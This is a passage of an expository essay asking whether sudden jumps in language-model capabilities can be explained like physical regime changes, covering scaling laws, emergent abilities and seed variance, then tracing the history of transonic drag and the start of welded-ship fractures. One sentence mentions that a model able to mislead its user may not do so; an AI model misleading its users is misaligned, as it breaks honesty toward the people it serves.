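# Whether sudden AI capability jumps can be explained in hindsight like physical regime changes

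## What counts as a sudden jump, and what would explain one?

Some systems change little across most of a range of conditions and a great deal within a narrow part of it. The drag on an aircraft climbs steeply as it nears the speed of sound. Steel that bends when warm can snap when cold, which is why some welded ships broke in two in the 1940s. A language model can fail a task at one size and pass it at the next size up. Scientists eventually found physical explanations for the drag and the broken ships, but researchers still argue over whether the changes in language models are real, come from the way people score the answers, or depend on luck in training.

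A jump is a large change in a measured quantity over a small change in the variable it is plotted against. Jumps in physics can make sense once someone finds the right variable, and the same might be true of jumps in AI. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which quantity jumps in an AI system and which variable it is plotted against. Answering both questions takes some knowledge of how people build and test these systems.

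### Training and testing a language model

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where one common method keeps "beautiful" whole and splits the rarer "Leiden" in two. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model may have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them.

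In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that came next. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Nobody programs the model to do arithmetic, so if the finished model can add, it learned to do so while learning to predict text.

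Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but is not yet much use for anything else. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions followed well and reward it for answers that people or automatic checkers approve. The training recipe is the sequence of stages and the data used in each.

Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text or computing power. It falls so smoothly that a fitted curve, called a scaling law, can predict a model's loss before anyone pays to train it. One well-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 models. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, and with the fitted values that van Duijn and colleagues report, it reads:

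loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor that no model gets below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of training text. Hoffmann's team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model of that size trained on that much text, and about 1.92 if the number of parameters doubles. The formula has no sudden drops, but it also doesn't cover specific skills such as arithmetic. Loss is an average over all sorts of text, so nobody can tell from a drop of 0.02 which questions the larger model will now get right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that Ganguli and colleagues described this in 2022 as a contrast between "predictability"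 in the general improvement and "surprise" in the specific capabilities.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to test what a model can do, and a metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. On multiple-choice questions the usual metric is accuracy, the percentage of right answers. With four options, guessing gets about 25 percent right, so a score close to that is "near-random". Exact match gives a point only when the whole answer agrees with the reference answer, so a sum with one wrong digit earns nothing. A metric based on the probability the model gave to the right answer can show progress even while the model still answers wrongly. Researchers disagree about how many jumps would remain under such a metric.

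Chance also plays a part, because a model's parameters start at random values and developers shuffle the training text. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The source data and settings are the same throughout, so runs of the same size differ only in seed. If the scores of such runs cluster around two separate values, such as clear failure and clear success, the distribution is bimodal, and any one run is poor evidence of what models of its size can do. This matters because, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out, scaling curves usually plot a single run at each size. Using the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting values it produces in a small model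 have no meaningful relation to those in a large one.

### Regimes and control variables

Freezing water is a well-understood example of a sudden jump. As water cools from 20 °C to 1 °C, its viscosity rises steadily by about 70 percent, and a curve fitted to a few measurements in that range can predict the rest. At −5 °C, water is ordinarily ice, and the curve no longer applies. In the liquid, thermal motion keeps breaking the bonds between molecules, so they slide past one another, but in ice the bonds hold them in a lattice.

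A regime is a range of conditions in which one mechanism dominates. Rules fitted within that range fail outside it. The control variable is the quantity that determines which regime a system is in, such as temperature for the glass of water.

The variable on the plot may not be the control variable. If the glass of water is left outdoors on a winter night, a chart of its stiffness against time may have a jump at three in the morning. The jump is real, but the hour doesn't explain it, and the chart would be a bad guide to the following night. The threshold can also change with other conditions. Seawater, for example, freezes closer to −2 °C. Very pure water, with nothing for crystals to start on, can stay liquid well below zero and then freeze abruptly at a moment nobody can predict.

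### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Researchers usually call sudden jumps in language models' capabilities "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces "emergence" to the study of complex systems, where it describes systems that nobody can explain just by looking at their parts. The word has a narrower meaning for language models, and CSET reports that confusion about the term has hampered discussion among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

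In the narrower sense, which comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the first definition specific to language models and the most used in the academic literature. Wei and colleagues add that extrapolating a scaling law from the smaller models would not have directly predicted the ability. They also describe a characteristic curve, with scores near random up to some threshold of scale and well above random after it. In their main plots, "scale" means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, or roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. One of their examples is a benchmark of short sums, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close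 to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that most emergent abilities are what they seem. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they distinguish sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go instantly from absent to present, from unpredictability, meaning that nobody seems able to foresee the scale at which this happens.

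How sudden a jump looks depends on how close the models are in size. A model with 1,000,000 parameters surely won't guess at random while one with 1,000,001 gets nine answers in ten right. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei calls this point reasonable in theory but replies that nobody has models so closely spaced. Google's PaLM models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei still finds it notable that scores are flat below some threshold and rise above it. That's a fair reply, but a "sudden" change may have taken an eightfold increase in size, which would be a large change in a physical variable such as airspeed.

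Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the method used to predict it. Wei and colleagues reason that because small models lack the ability, nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating their performance. That argument applies only to extrapolation from performance. A row of near-zero scores gives no hint of where the scores will start to rise, but some other measurement on the same small models might, and so might a theory. Similarly, someone who had only the viscosity curve for liquid water would never foresee ice, but someone with a thermometer and a freezer could find the freezing point in an afternoon. In the post, Wei leaves open whether a smoother measurement could predict when an ability will arrive.

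Sharpness and unpredictability can also occur separately. Tap water freezes sharply, but people can predict when it will freeze. An ability might improve gradually over ten model sizes and still surprise everybody because nobody had thought to test for it.

Wei and colleagues call the change a phase transition, the physicist's term for events such as freezing. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, credits them with making that comparison concrete and rigorous. This seems too generous. An explanation of freezing identifies the control variable and the mechanism on each side of the threshold, and Wei and colleagues had not identified the control variable. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do, and they advised treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. Model size might drive the change,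 as temperature drives freezing, or it might only increase alongside whatever does.

### Three kinds of jump in AI

Wei and colleagues define a sudden jump by comparing models of different sizes. In the cleanest case, one team trains models of several sizes with the same recipe, keeping everything except size and compute as constant as it can. The team then plots each finished model's score against size or compute and finds a large gap between neighbouring models.

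Jumps can also happen within a single training run. The size is then fixed, and the horizontal axis counts training steps. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, called checkpoints, and test them one by one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, define a "point of emergence" for such a run, the first step at which the right token becomes the model's most probable next token. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) has a geometric criterion instead. For a score f and a chosen interval Δ, it picks the step t at which

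[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, which is roughly where the curve accelerates most. Almost any curve has such a point, so the formula can locate a break but can't establish that there is one. The paper also uses "breakthroughs", "phase transitions", "breaks" and "emergence" interchangeably, as earlier literature had done, and with that vocabulary it is easy to lose track of which axis a jump lies along.

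The public mostly notices jumps between model generations, when a company releases a model that can do things its previous model couldn't. The horizontal axis for these jumps is at best time, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and training method, and often in how much computing it does while answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing in initial training. The report also notes that outsiders know little about how companies develop most of the leading systems. Generations may also differ in behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, since a model that is able to mislead its user may not do so.

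Evidence about one kind of jump is weak evidence about another. Suppose that every model in some family learns to add abruptly, at a training step that varies with the seed and tends to come earlier in larger models. Every successful run would contain a jump, but the average final score could still rise gradually with model size, because a growing share of runs would learn to add before training ended. Now suppose that a small model never learns to add while a large one learns gradually. Final scores would jump between the two sizes even though neither training run contained a jump. Averaging over tasks raises a similar problem. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) argues that a model goes through many breakthroughs in training and that averaging all the data into one loss curve hides most of them. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abrupt learning of particular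 skills.

Extrapolating from one generation of models to the next is even riskier than extrapolating across sizes, because the training recipe changes. On the benchmark of short sums, GPT-3 first scored above the floor at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23, roughly five times as many. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near random while PaLM with 62 billion scored above it. PaLM at that size had also used less training compute, so neither size nor compute alone can be the control variable. They suggest that better training data and differences in design explain the result, but testing each difference separately would have cost too much. A threshold measured in one family of models therefore depends on that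 family's recipe and may not apply to the next release.

When many things change between two model releases, we can't tell from the jump alone which change caused it, or whether a model halfway between the two would have shown about half the improvement.

### Three questions to ask of a jump

A sudden jump, whether in steel or in software, raises three separate questions: whether anyone can explain it afterwards, whether anyone could have known it was coming, and whether anyone could have predicted where it would occur. People often confuse these questions and assume that a good explanation after the event shows it was foreseeable. People could predict the temperature at which water freezes long before they had a molecular explanation. With very pure water, a physicist can explain why a particular drop froze when it did, but may still have been unable to predict the moment.

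A hindsight explanation is an account of why a jump happened, given after someone has observed it. To match the account of freezing, it would have to identify the control variable, describe the mechanism that dominates on each side of the jump, and explain why one mechanism overtakes the other at that particular value. "The model got big enough" only proposes model size as the control variable, and PaLM's results on those 14 tasks are evidence against that proposal.

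Predicting that a jump will occur is easier than predicting where. Someone who has watched wax and lead solidify might reasonably guess that water will also solidify at some temperature, without knowing which. Wei and colleagues made this kind of forecast in 2022 when they named tasks that language models could not yet do as "prime candidates for future emergence". They did not specify the model size or date at which they expected this to happen.

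Predicting where a jump will occur means specifying a point in advance, such as an airspeed, a temperature or an amount of training compute. For jumps across model sizes, that point is a parameter count or a compute budget. For jumps within a training run it is a training step, and for jumps between generations it is a particular release. A company or government preparing for the next model would most like to know the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge.

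## Why does drag rise near the speed of sound, and was it foreseen?

Aircraft drag is a good first case because engineers measured the jump for years before anyone explained it, and historians have recorded who knew what and when. The control variable is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow* gives the speed of sound as 761 miles per hour at sea level and 660 at an altitude of 15 kilometres, where the air is colder. An aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour is therefore at Mach 0.79 at sea level and Mach 0.91 at 15 kilometres. On a plot of drag against airspeed, the rise would appear at different speeds at different altitudes.

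### From smooth flow to shock wave

Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so some of it moves faster, relative to the wing, than the aircraft does. At low speeds, the pressure over the wing falls and recovers smoothly from front to back. As the aircraft accelerates, the fastest air above the wing reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. The flight Mach number at which this first happens is called the critical Mach number, and it is typically about 0.75 for a conventional wing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Man Who Could See Air*. At higher speeds, a pocket of supersonic flow spreads over the top of the wing.

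The air in that pocket has to slow down again before it leaves the back of the wing. In subsonic flow it would slow gradually, because pressure changes travel through air at the speed of sound and can move upstream, where the oncoming air adjusts to them. They can't move upstream through supersonic air, so the flow usually slows all at once, across a shock wave thinner than a sheet of paper, where pressure, temperature and density rise almost discontinuously. Mason (2006), in *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings*, notes that a designer can shape a wing to avoid the shock, but usually for only one combination of speed and lift.

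A shock adds drag in two ways. It turns some of the energy supplied by the engines into heat, and the resulting resistance is called wave drag. It also disturbs the boundary layer, the thin film of air next to the wing that friction has already slowed. This air has too little momentum to keep moving against the steep rise in pressure at the shock, so it breaks away from the surface and leaves a broad, turbulent wake. Lift falls because it depends on fast, low-pressure air following the top of the wing, and drag can double or triple.

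As the aircraft goes faster, the flow becomes more orderly again. The shock moves back along the wing, and a second shock forms underneath. Becker, an engineer who spent his career on the problem, reports in his first-hand account *The High-Speed Frontier* (1980) that lift starts to recover at about Mach 0.9. By Mach 0.95 the shocks have usually reached the trailing edge and the flow follows the surface again. Above Mach 1 another shock stands ahead of the wing, and nearly all the flow around the wing is supersonic. The subsonic and supersonic regimes are thus both fairly orderly. Between them, from roughly Mach 0.8 to 1.2, is a mixed regime that engineers call transonic. The drag coefficient, which is drag with the ordinary effects of speed, air density and wing area divided out, peaks near Mach 1 and then declines.

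### What engineers knew by the 1920s

Becker traces the first observation of the effect to Benjamin Robins, a British scientist of the 1740s. Robins fired projectiles into a ballistic pendulum, a heavy target whose swing is used to calculate the projectile's speed, and found that air resistance began to follow a different law at about the speed of sound.

The theory of shock waves is also older than powered flight. William Rankine, an engineering professor at Glasgow, derived the equations for flow through a shock in 1870, and the French ballistics expert Pierre Hugoniot derived them independently in 1887. Ernst Mach photographed the shock waves around a bullet that same year, according to Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*. Given the speed, pressure and density of the air entering a shock, the Rankine-Hugoniot equations give the values on the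 far side. But they apply only once a shock exists, so engineers can't use them to predict whether one will form on a wing flying below the speed of sound, or how it would affect the boundary layer.

Propellers had this problem before wings did. Aircraft of the First World War typically flew at less than 125 miles per hour, but their propeller tips could approach or exceed the speed of sound. In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, engineers with the US Army, built a wind tunnel that blew air at up to 465 miles per hour through a test section 14 inches across. They tested six airfoils, the cross-sections of wings or blades, that were 8 to 20 percent as thick as they were long from front to back. Above what they called a "critical speed", lift fell and drag rose. One airfoil, tilted at eight degrees to the airstream, lost much of its lift at about 350 miles per hour. Thinner airfoils had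 higher critical speeds.

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, published these results in 1920. They were the first published measurements of the effect on an airfoil, but the accompanying explanation was wrong. George de Bothezat, an aerodynamicist working for NACA, proposed that air has a limiting shear stress and tears away from the blade once the flow exceeds it. Becker points out that this hypothesis ignored the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound, which physicists had identified as the controlling quantity by the end of the nineteenth century. De Bothezat's account was easy to fit to the results, since one can attribute almost any speed threshold to a limit on something, and later researchers did not use it.

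Nobody should have been surprised that a jump existed. Engineers had learned from the motion of bullets to expect trouble, and Sylvanus Reed, an inventor who was testing thin metal propellers at about the same time, wrote of a "tradition" among aeronautical engineers that it begins at or near the speed of sound. But they still had to learn how strongly the threshold depended on shape. Caldwell and Fales's thicker airfoils were already failing in a tunnel that never got beyond about Mach 0.64, while Reed ran thin blades at tip speeds of nearly 1.5 times the speed of sound and found only a small loss of performance. In British tests of a wooden propeller with tips 10 percent thick, losses began at a tip speed of Mach 0.78, and by Mach 1.08 the efficiency had fallen from 67 to 36 percent.

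Hugh Dryden, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards, and two colleagues came close to the right explanation a few years later. In *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Airfoils at High Speeds* (Briggs, Hull and Dryden, 1925), they tested six propeller sections in the jet from a large industrial compressor, at speeds up to about Mach 0.95. They suggested that drag rises once the air at any point along the wing reaches the speed of sound. Since air speeds up more over a thick or steeply tilted wing, this would explain why such wings failed at lower speeds.

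Briggs and Dryden then measured the pressure at 13 positions on an airfoil. Their second jet was two inches wide, and each model had room for at most two pressure holes, so they spread the positions over seven copies. Above the critical speed, the pressure on the upper surface rose suddenly between a third and a half of the way back and then stayed almost level. When a wing stalls at low speed, the air separates from it and produces the same plateau. They inferred that the air was separating here too, and streaks in oil painted on the models confirmed it.

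Briggs and his colleagues still missed the shock. They believed that the pressure in a moving stream couldn't fall below its value at the speed of sound, so they attributed the lower readings to pockets of dead air. Becker later found clear signs of supersonic flow in their figures. Anderson writes that in 1924 nobody had any fundamental understanding of what caused the losses, while Becker writes that the 1925 suggestion has held up. Both judgements seem fair, because the group had the right condition for the threshold but not the mechanism that connects it to the drag.

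### A formula that fails at the threshold

Meanwhile the British aerodynamicist Hermann Glauert had worked out how to correct low-speed theory for the fact that air compresses. Ludwig Prandtl had derived the same rule in Germany a few years earlier without publishing it, so it carries both names. It applies to the pressure coefficient, which is the difference between the pressure at a point on the wing and the pressure of the undisturbed air, divided by half the air density times the square of the flight speed. A negative value means suction. The Prandtl-Glauert rule is

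pressure coefficient at Mach M = low-speed pressure coefficient × 1/√(1 − M²)

The factor is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 1.40 at Mach 0.7 and 2.29 at Mach 0.9. It multiplies both pressure and lift, and teaching slides from Georgia Tech show that it agrees well with pressures measured on a standard airfoil. An engineer who had checked it at Mach 0.5 would have had good reason to trust it. But it implies that a wing held at the same angle has more than twice its low-speed lift coefficient at Mach 0.9, whereas a thick wing loses lift well before that speed. The factor also can't predict the rise in drag, because the theory behind it leaves out friction and gives an airfoil zero drag at low speed, which remains zero when multiplied by any factor.

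The reason for the failure lies in a term that the derivation leaves out. Mason gives an approximate equation for the flow past a thin airfoil, which can be written as

[1 − M² − (γ + 1)M²u] φ_xx + φ_yy = 0

In this equation, u is the local increase in air speed as a fraction of the flight speed, and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. The quantity φ is used to calculate how the wing disturbs the air's velocity, and φ_xx and φ_yy are its second derivatives along and across the stream. Dropping the term that contains u leaves the equation behind the Prandtl-Glauert rule. At a point where the air moves 10 percent faster than the aircraft, u is 0.1. At Mach 0.5 the bracket is then 0.75 − 0.06, and dropping the 0.06 makes little difference. At Mach 0.9 the bracket is 0.19 − 0.194, which is just below zero, so dropping the 0.194 changes its sign from negative to positive.

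The bracket's sign determines what kind of equation this is. A disturbance at one point affects the flow in every direction if the bracket is positive, as in subsonic air, but only a region downstream if it is negative, as in supersonic air. Leaving out the small term therefore rules out the supersonic pocket. That omission is why the Prandtl-Glauert rule works within the subsonic regime, and also why it can't be used to predict where that regime ends.

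John Stack, an engineer at NACA's Langley laboratory, reached the same conclusion by experiment. In a 1933 report, he found that the available theory was accurate enough for most purposes, but only below the speed at which the flow broke down. He called this breakdown the "compressibility burble" but still couldn't say what caused it.

### The photographs of 1934

Stack's superior, Eastman Jacobs, was an amateur astronomer who knew an optical test for telescope mirrors. He suggested a similar method, the schlieren system, which turns differences in air density into patterns of light and dark. Shock waves should be visible this way because they involve very large density differences. The Langley engineers built a crude version with lenses of reading-glass quality and first tested a cylinder half an inch across. Shock waves and separated flow appeared when the airstream reached only about 0.6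 times the speed of sound.

People came from all over the laboratory to look. Theodore Theodorsen, Langley's leading theorist, declared that the apparent shock waves must be an "optical illusion" because the stream was subsonic. He was right about the stream, but he should have reasoned from the local speed of the air beside the cylinder.

Photographs of an airfoil soon showed a shock standing on the upper surface, with the flow separating where the shock met the boundary layer. In a fuller 1938 report, *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*, Stack and two colleagues identified the shock as the source of the added drag, but warned that a complete understanding would require considerably more experiments.

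The explanation came about fifteen years after Caldwell and Fales's measurements. Little of that delay was due to missing physics, since Rankine's equations were 64 years old by 1934 and Mach had photographed shocks around bullets in 1887. Becker thinks Langley could have had its answer about five years sooner. It had a suitable tunnel in 1929, but the staff were using it to collect lift and drag figures for designers. They also set aside the tunnel's early results after the British theorist G. I. Taylor doubted them. The existing measurements showed that drag rose and at roughly what speed, but more measurements of the same kind would probably not have revealed the shock.

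### Calculating the threshold in advance

In 1935 Jacobs took the photographs to a conference in Rome, along with a formula relating the suction on a wing at low speed to its critical Mach number, the Mach number at which the air over the wing first reaches the speed of sound. Engineers could therefore estimate the critical Mach number from low-speed pressures, which they could measure in an ordinary slow wind tunnel or calculate with simple theory.

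The calculation needs the pressure coefficient that corresponds to air moving at exactly the speed of sound. For flight at Mach M it is

(2 / γM²) × { [ (2 + (γ − 1)M²) / (γ + 1) ]^(γ/(γ−1)) − 1 }

A teaching example from Embry-Riddle (2025), an aeronautical university, uses a thin airfoil with a minimum pressure coefficient of −0.5 at low speed. Where the pressure is lowest, the air moves about 22 percent faster than the aircraft. The Prandtl-Glauert rule gives the pressure coefficient there at higher flight speeds. The critical Mach number is the flight Mach number at which that coefficient reaches the value for air flowing at the local speed of sound.

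| Flight Mach number | Pressure coefficient from the Prandtl-Glauert rule | Pressure coefficient at the speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.63 | −1.29 |
| 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.70 |

The suction is too weak for sonic flow at Mach 0.70 and slightly more than enough at 0.72. It is just strong enough at about Mach 0.716, or some 545 miles per hour at sea level. The same calculation for Embry-Riddle's medium and thick airfoils, with low-speed pressure coefficients of −1.0 and −1.5, gives critical Mach numbers of about 0.61 and 0.54. Caldwell and Fales had found in their tunnel that thin sections reach higher speeds before drag rises sharply, and Jacobs's method could be used to calculate how much higher.

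The prediction also relies on a rule that fails beyond the threshold. This is valid because the calculation uses the rule only up to the point where sonic flow first appears. The rule is approximate even there, so the third decimal place of the result means little.

A more serious limitation is that the critical Mach number marks the first sonic flow, while a designer wants to know when drag will rise. That normally happens at a somewhat higher Mach number, by an amount that depends on the wing. Becker recalls that by the mid-1940s researchers generally agreed that the critical Mach number was a poor guide to the drag rise across different wing sections. Nitzberg and Crandall (1949), in *A Study of Flow Changes Associated with Airfoil Section Drag Rise*, found a better indicator for moderately thick airfoils. It is the Mach number at which the air becomes sonic at the crest, where the surface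 is parallel to the oncoming stream.

### Where on the curve is the jump?

Even with perfect data, nobody could read off the exact speed at which drag jumps, because the curve has no break in it. Engineers speak of a drag-divergence Mach number, and Mason remarks that several definitions are available. He uses the point where the drag coefficient is increasing at a rate of 0.10 per unit of Mach number. For the shape of the curve he adopts an empirical formula:

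added drag coefficient = 20 × (M − critical Mach number)⁴

The added drag is 0.0001 when the aircraft is 0.05 above its critical Mach number, 0.002 at 0.10 above, and 0.032 at 0.20 above. Doubling the excess speed multiplies the added drag by sixteen. Mason finds that estimates from this curve agree well with flight tests of the Boeing 747 over a wide range of speeds.

On this curve, Mason's definition puts drag divergence 0.108 above the critical Mach number. Some engineers instead use the point where the added drag reaches 0.002, which is 0.100 above, and others use 0.005, which is 0.126 above. The choice is arbitrary, but it moves the threshold by less than 0.03, or about 20 miles per hour at sea level. On a gentler curve the three definitions would lie much further apart, and it would matter a good deal which one someone forecasting a jump meant.

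### The P-38 and the X-1

Whole aircraft were by now approaching the speeds at which propellers had run into trouble. In 1931 a British racing seaplane set a record of just over 400 miles per hour, more than half the speed of sound. Stack noticed, and in January 1934 published an article warning aeronautical engineers that they could no longer treat air as incompressible. Lockheed began design studies for its P-38 fighter two years later.

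In November 1941 Ralph Virden, a Lockheed test pilot, could not pull a P-38 out of a high-speed dive and died in the crash. Other P-38 pilots also found that beyond a certain speed the controls felt locked and the nose dropped further. Stack worked out that the wing was losing lift as the flow over it broke down. With less lift, the wing pushed less air downward behind it, so the air met the tail at a different angle and lifted it, which tipped the aircraft into a steeper dive. His remedy was a flap under the wing that restored the lift.

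Researchers had published the loss of lift by 1920, but its effect on the balance of a complete aircraft came as a surprise. The aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán remembered designers around 1941 as "rather frantic" and inclined to blame a failure of aerodynamic theory. Specialists at Langley could have told them that lift would fall, but it is less clear that anyone had worked out in advance how this would affect the tail.

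The specialists also misjudged how fast aeroplanes could fly. When Becker joined Langley in 1936, he learned that the probable upper limit was about 550 miles per hour, because drag beyond that speed would be "like throwing out an anchor". This was a reasonable estimate of where drag would rise, but aeroplanes could go faster. The forecast assumed piston engines, which can't take in more air as an aircraft speeds up, as jet engines do, and this limits their power. Germany had a jet fighter capable of about 550 miles per hour in service by 1944, and Becker later concluded that the "sound barrier" had been due as much to the limits of piston engines as to those of wings.

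In 1935 the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed a reporter a plot of drag shooting up "like a barrier", and newspapers spread the idea that no aircraft could ever fly faster than sound. Most engineers knew this was wrong, because bullets and shells routinely flew that fast. But they didn't know how large the drag would be at its peak, because the flow in wind tunnels choked near Mach 1 as it squeezed past the model, which made the measurements worthless. Ballistics experts had data from above the speed of sound and aerodynamicists had data from well below it, but there was a gap in between.

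Stack therefore argued for a jet built purely to take measurements in the gap, which would take off from the ground and approach Mach 1 gradually over many flights. The Army, which was paying, chose a rocket aircraft that would show early on that supersonic flight was possible. While Bell was designing the X-1, NACA collected what data it could by dropping models from bombers, firing them on rockets, and mounting small test wings in the supersonic flow above the wing of a diving fighter. NACA also equipped the X-1 with instruments.

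On 14 October 1947 a bomber released the X-1 over the Californian desert, and Chuck Yeager flew it to Mach 1.06. The flight was smooth, without the violent shaking or loss of control that some engineers had feared. Anderson writes that no wind tunnel data existed for the regime Yeager entered beyond Mach 0.85. But Becker recalls that Langley had measured the pressures on an airfoil at Mach 1 early in 1947, in a new type of tunnel. By the spring of 1948 he had written a summary of how airfoils behave through the whole transonic range, and the pressure measurements he saw from the X-1's wing about a year later confirmed what he expected. The two accounts are compatible if Anderson means complete aircraft, for which tunnel data were still lacking. For the flow over the wing, the X-1 tested an explanation that engineers already had.

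### Moving the threshold

An engineer who knows what causes the drag rise can try to postpone it. Mason gives a rule of thumb, the Korn equation, that shows how much there is to gain:

drag-divergence Mach number = κ − (lift coefficient)/10 − (thickness ÷ length of the airfoil from front to back)

κ depends on the type of airfoil and is 0.87 for a family that NACA developed in the 1940s. With a lift coefficient of 0.4 and a thickness of 12 percent, a straight wing reaches drag divergence at Mach 0.71. Thinning the wing to 8 percent raises this to 0.75. Sweeping the original 12 percent wing back by 30 degrees instead raises it to about 0.78, according to a version of the equation that allows for sweep.

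Caldwell and Fales had found the advantage of thin sections by measurement, and Reed had put it to use, without relying on the explanation. The German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann proposed swept wings from theory in 1935, at the same Rome conference where Jacobs showed his photographs. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes a swept wing as having virtually the same effect as a thinner one. American designers adopted sweep only after the war, when they saw the German research. They then redesigned the F-86 fighter and the B-47 bomber with swept wings, while the X-1 had straight wings.

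The area rule was less obvious. In 1951 Richard Whitcomb, another Langley engineer, realised that the shocks around an aircraft near Mach 1 depend on how its total cross-sectional area changes from nose to tail. Wings add area abruptly, so narrowing the fuselage where they join it smooths the change. Smithsonian magazine reports that this cut the drag rise by half. NACA published the work openly as *A Study of the Zero-Lift Drag-Rise Characteristics of Wing-Body Combinations* (Whitcomb, 1956).

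An independent test also supported the area rule. Convair was finishing the prototype of a fighter, the F-102, with a conventional fuselage. Whitcomb's analysis indicated that it wouldn't reach the supersonic speed that the Air Force required, but Convair's managers were unwilling to change the design. The prototype fell short, as predicted. Convair then followed the rule and built a new version with a narrowed waist, which passed Mach 1 while still climbing.

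By then engineers could also predict the threshold of a new design. Johnson (1953), in *An Empirical Method for the Prediction of Airplane Drag Divergence Mach Number*, gave a formula for complete aircraft that was accurate to within 2 percent. It applied to wings 4 to 12 percent thick with up to 47 degrees of sweep, and to fuselages of the usual convex shape. Johnson had fitted the formula to experience rather than deriving it from the laws of flow, so there was no guarantee it would hold for aircraft outside those limits.

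No one could have derived such a formula in 1953. The equation for transonic flow is hard to solve because the term in u, the local speed-up, makes the equation's type at each point depend on the solution. Two theorists, Guderley and Yoshihara, had solved it in 1948 for the special case of a wedge at Mach 1, but solving it for wings required computers. In January 1970 Earll Murman and Julian Cole presented a method that divides the flow into a grid and checks at each point whether the air is subsonic or supersonic. At subsonic points the computer uses values from both sides, and at supersonic points only values from upstream. The calculation then produces shocks without anyone having to specify their locations.

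Without waiting for that, Whitcomb set out in the 1960s to find a wing section with a weaker shock. He worked by hand in the wind tunnel, building up the surface with car body putty and filing it away until the pressures looked right. The resulting "supercritical" airfoils have a blunt nose, a nearly flat top and a hooked trailing edge. Their κ in the Korn equation is 0.95. An engineer who used the older value of 0.87 would have placed their drag rise too low by 0.08 in Mach number, or about 60 miles per hour at sea level.

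## Why did welded ships break in two, and what did the explanation add?

Drag rises on every wing that nears the speed of sound, so anyone with a fast enough airstream could study it. Broken ships were a harder problem because an explanation had to cover both the ships that broke and the ones that didn't. During the Second World War, a few American merchant ships snapped in two, some in calm water, while hundreds of others built from the same drawings stayed whole.

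### The Schenectady

At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at a dock in Portland, Oregon, a few days after completing its sea trials. According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute TWI, the air was at about −3 °C, the harbour water was at about 4 °C, and the wind was light. People heard the noise a mile away. The crack ran through the deck, down both sides, and through the internal bulkheads and girders. Only the bottom plating held, so the hull folded there and the middle of the ship rose clear of the water.

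A floating hull acts as a long beam. If its ends weigh more than the water beneath them can support, they droop and stretch the deck. But the calculated stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck was only 68 megapascals (MPa), about a third of what ordinary ship steel could take before it began to deform permanently. The crack had started at a defective weld, in a part of the deck where the design already concentrated the stress.

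The ship was a T2 tanker. American yards built T2s alongside a much larger number of Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel. The Liberty design came from an old British steamer with riveted plates. *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), by a US Senate special committee, described the switch from rivets to welding as the biggest departure from the original method of construction. Welding was faster and saved the weight of the overlapping plates that rivets need.

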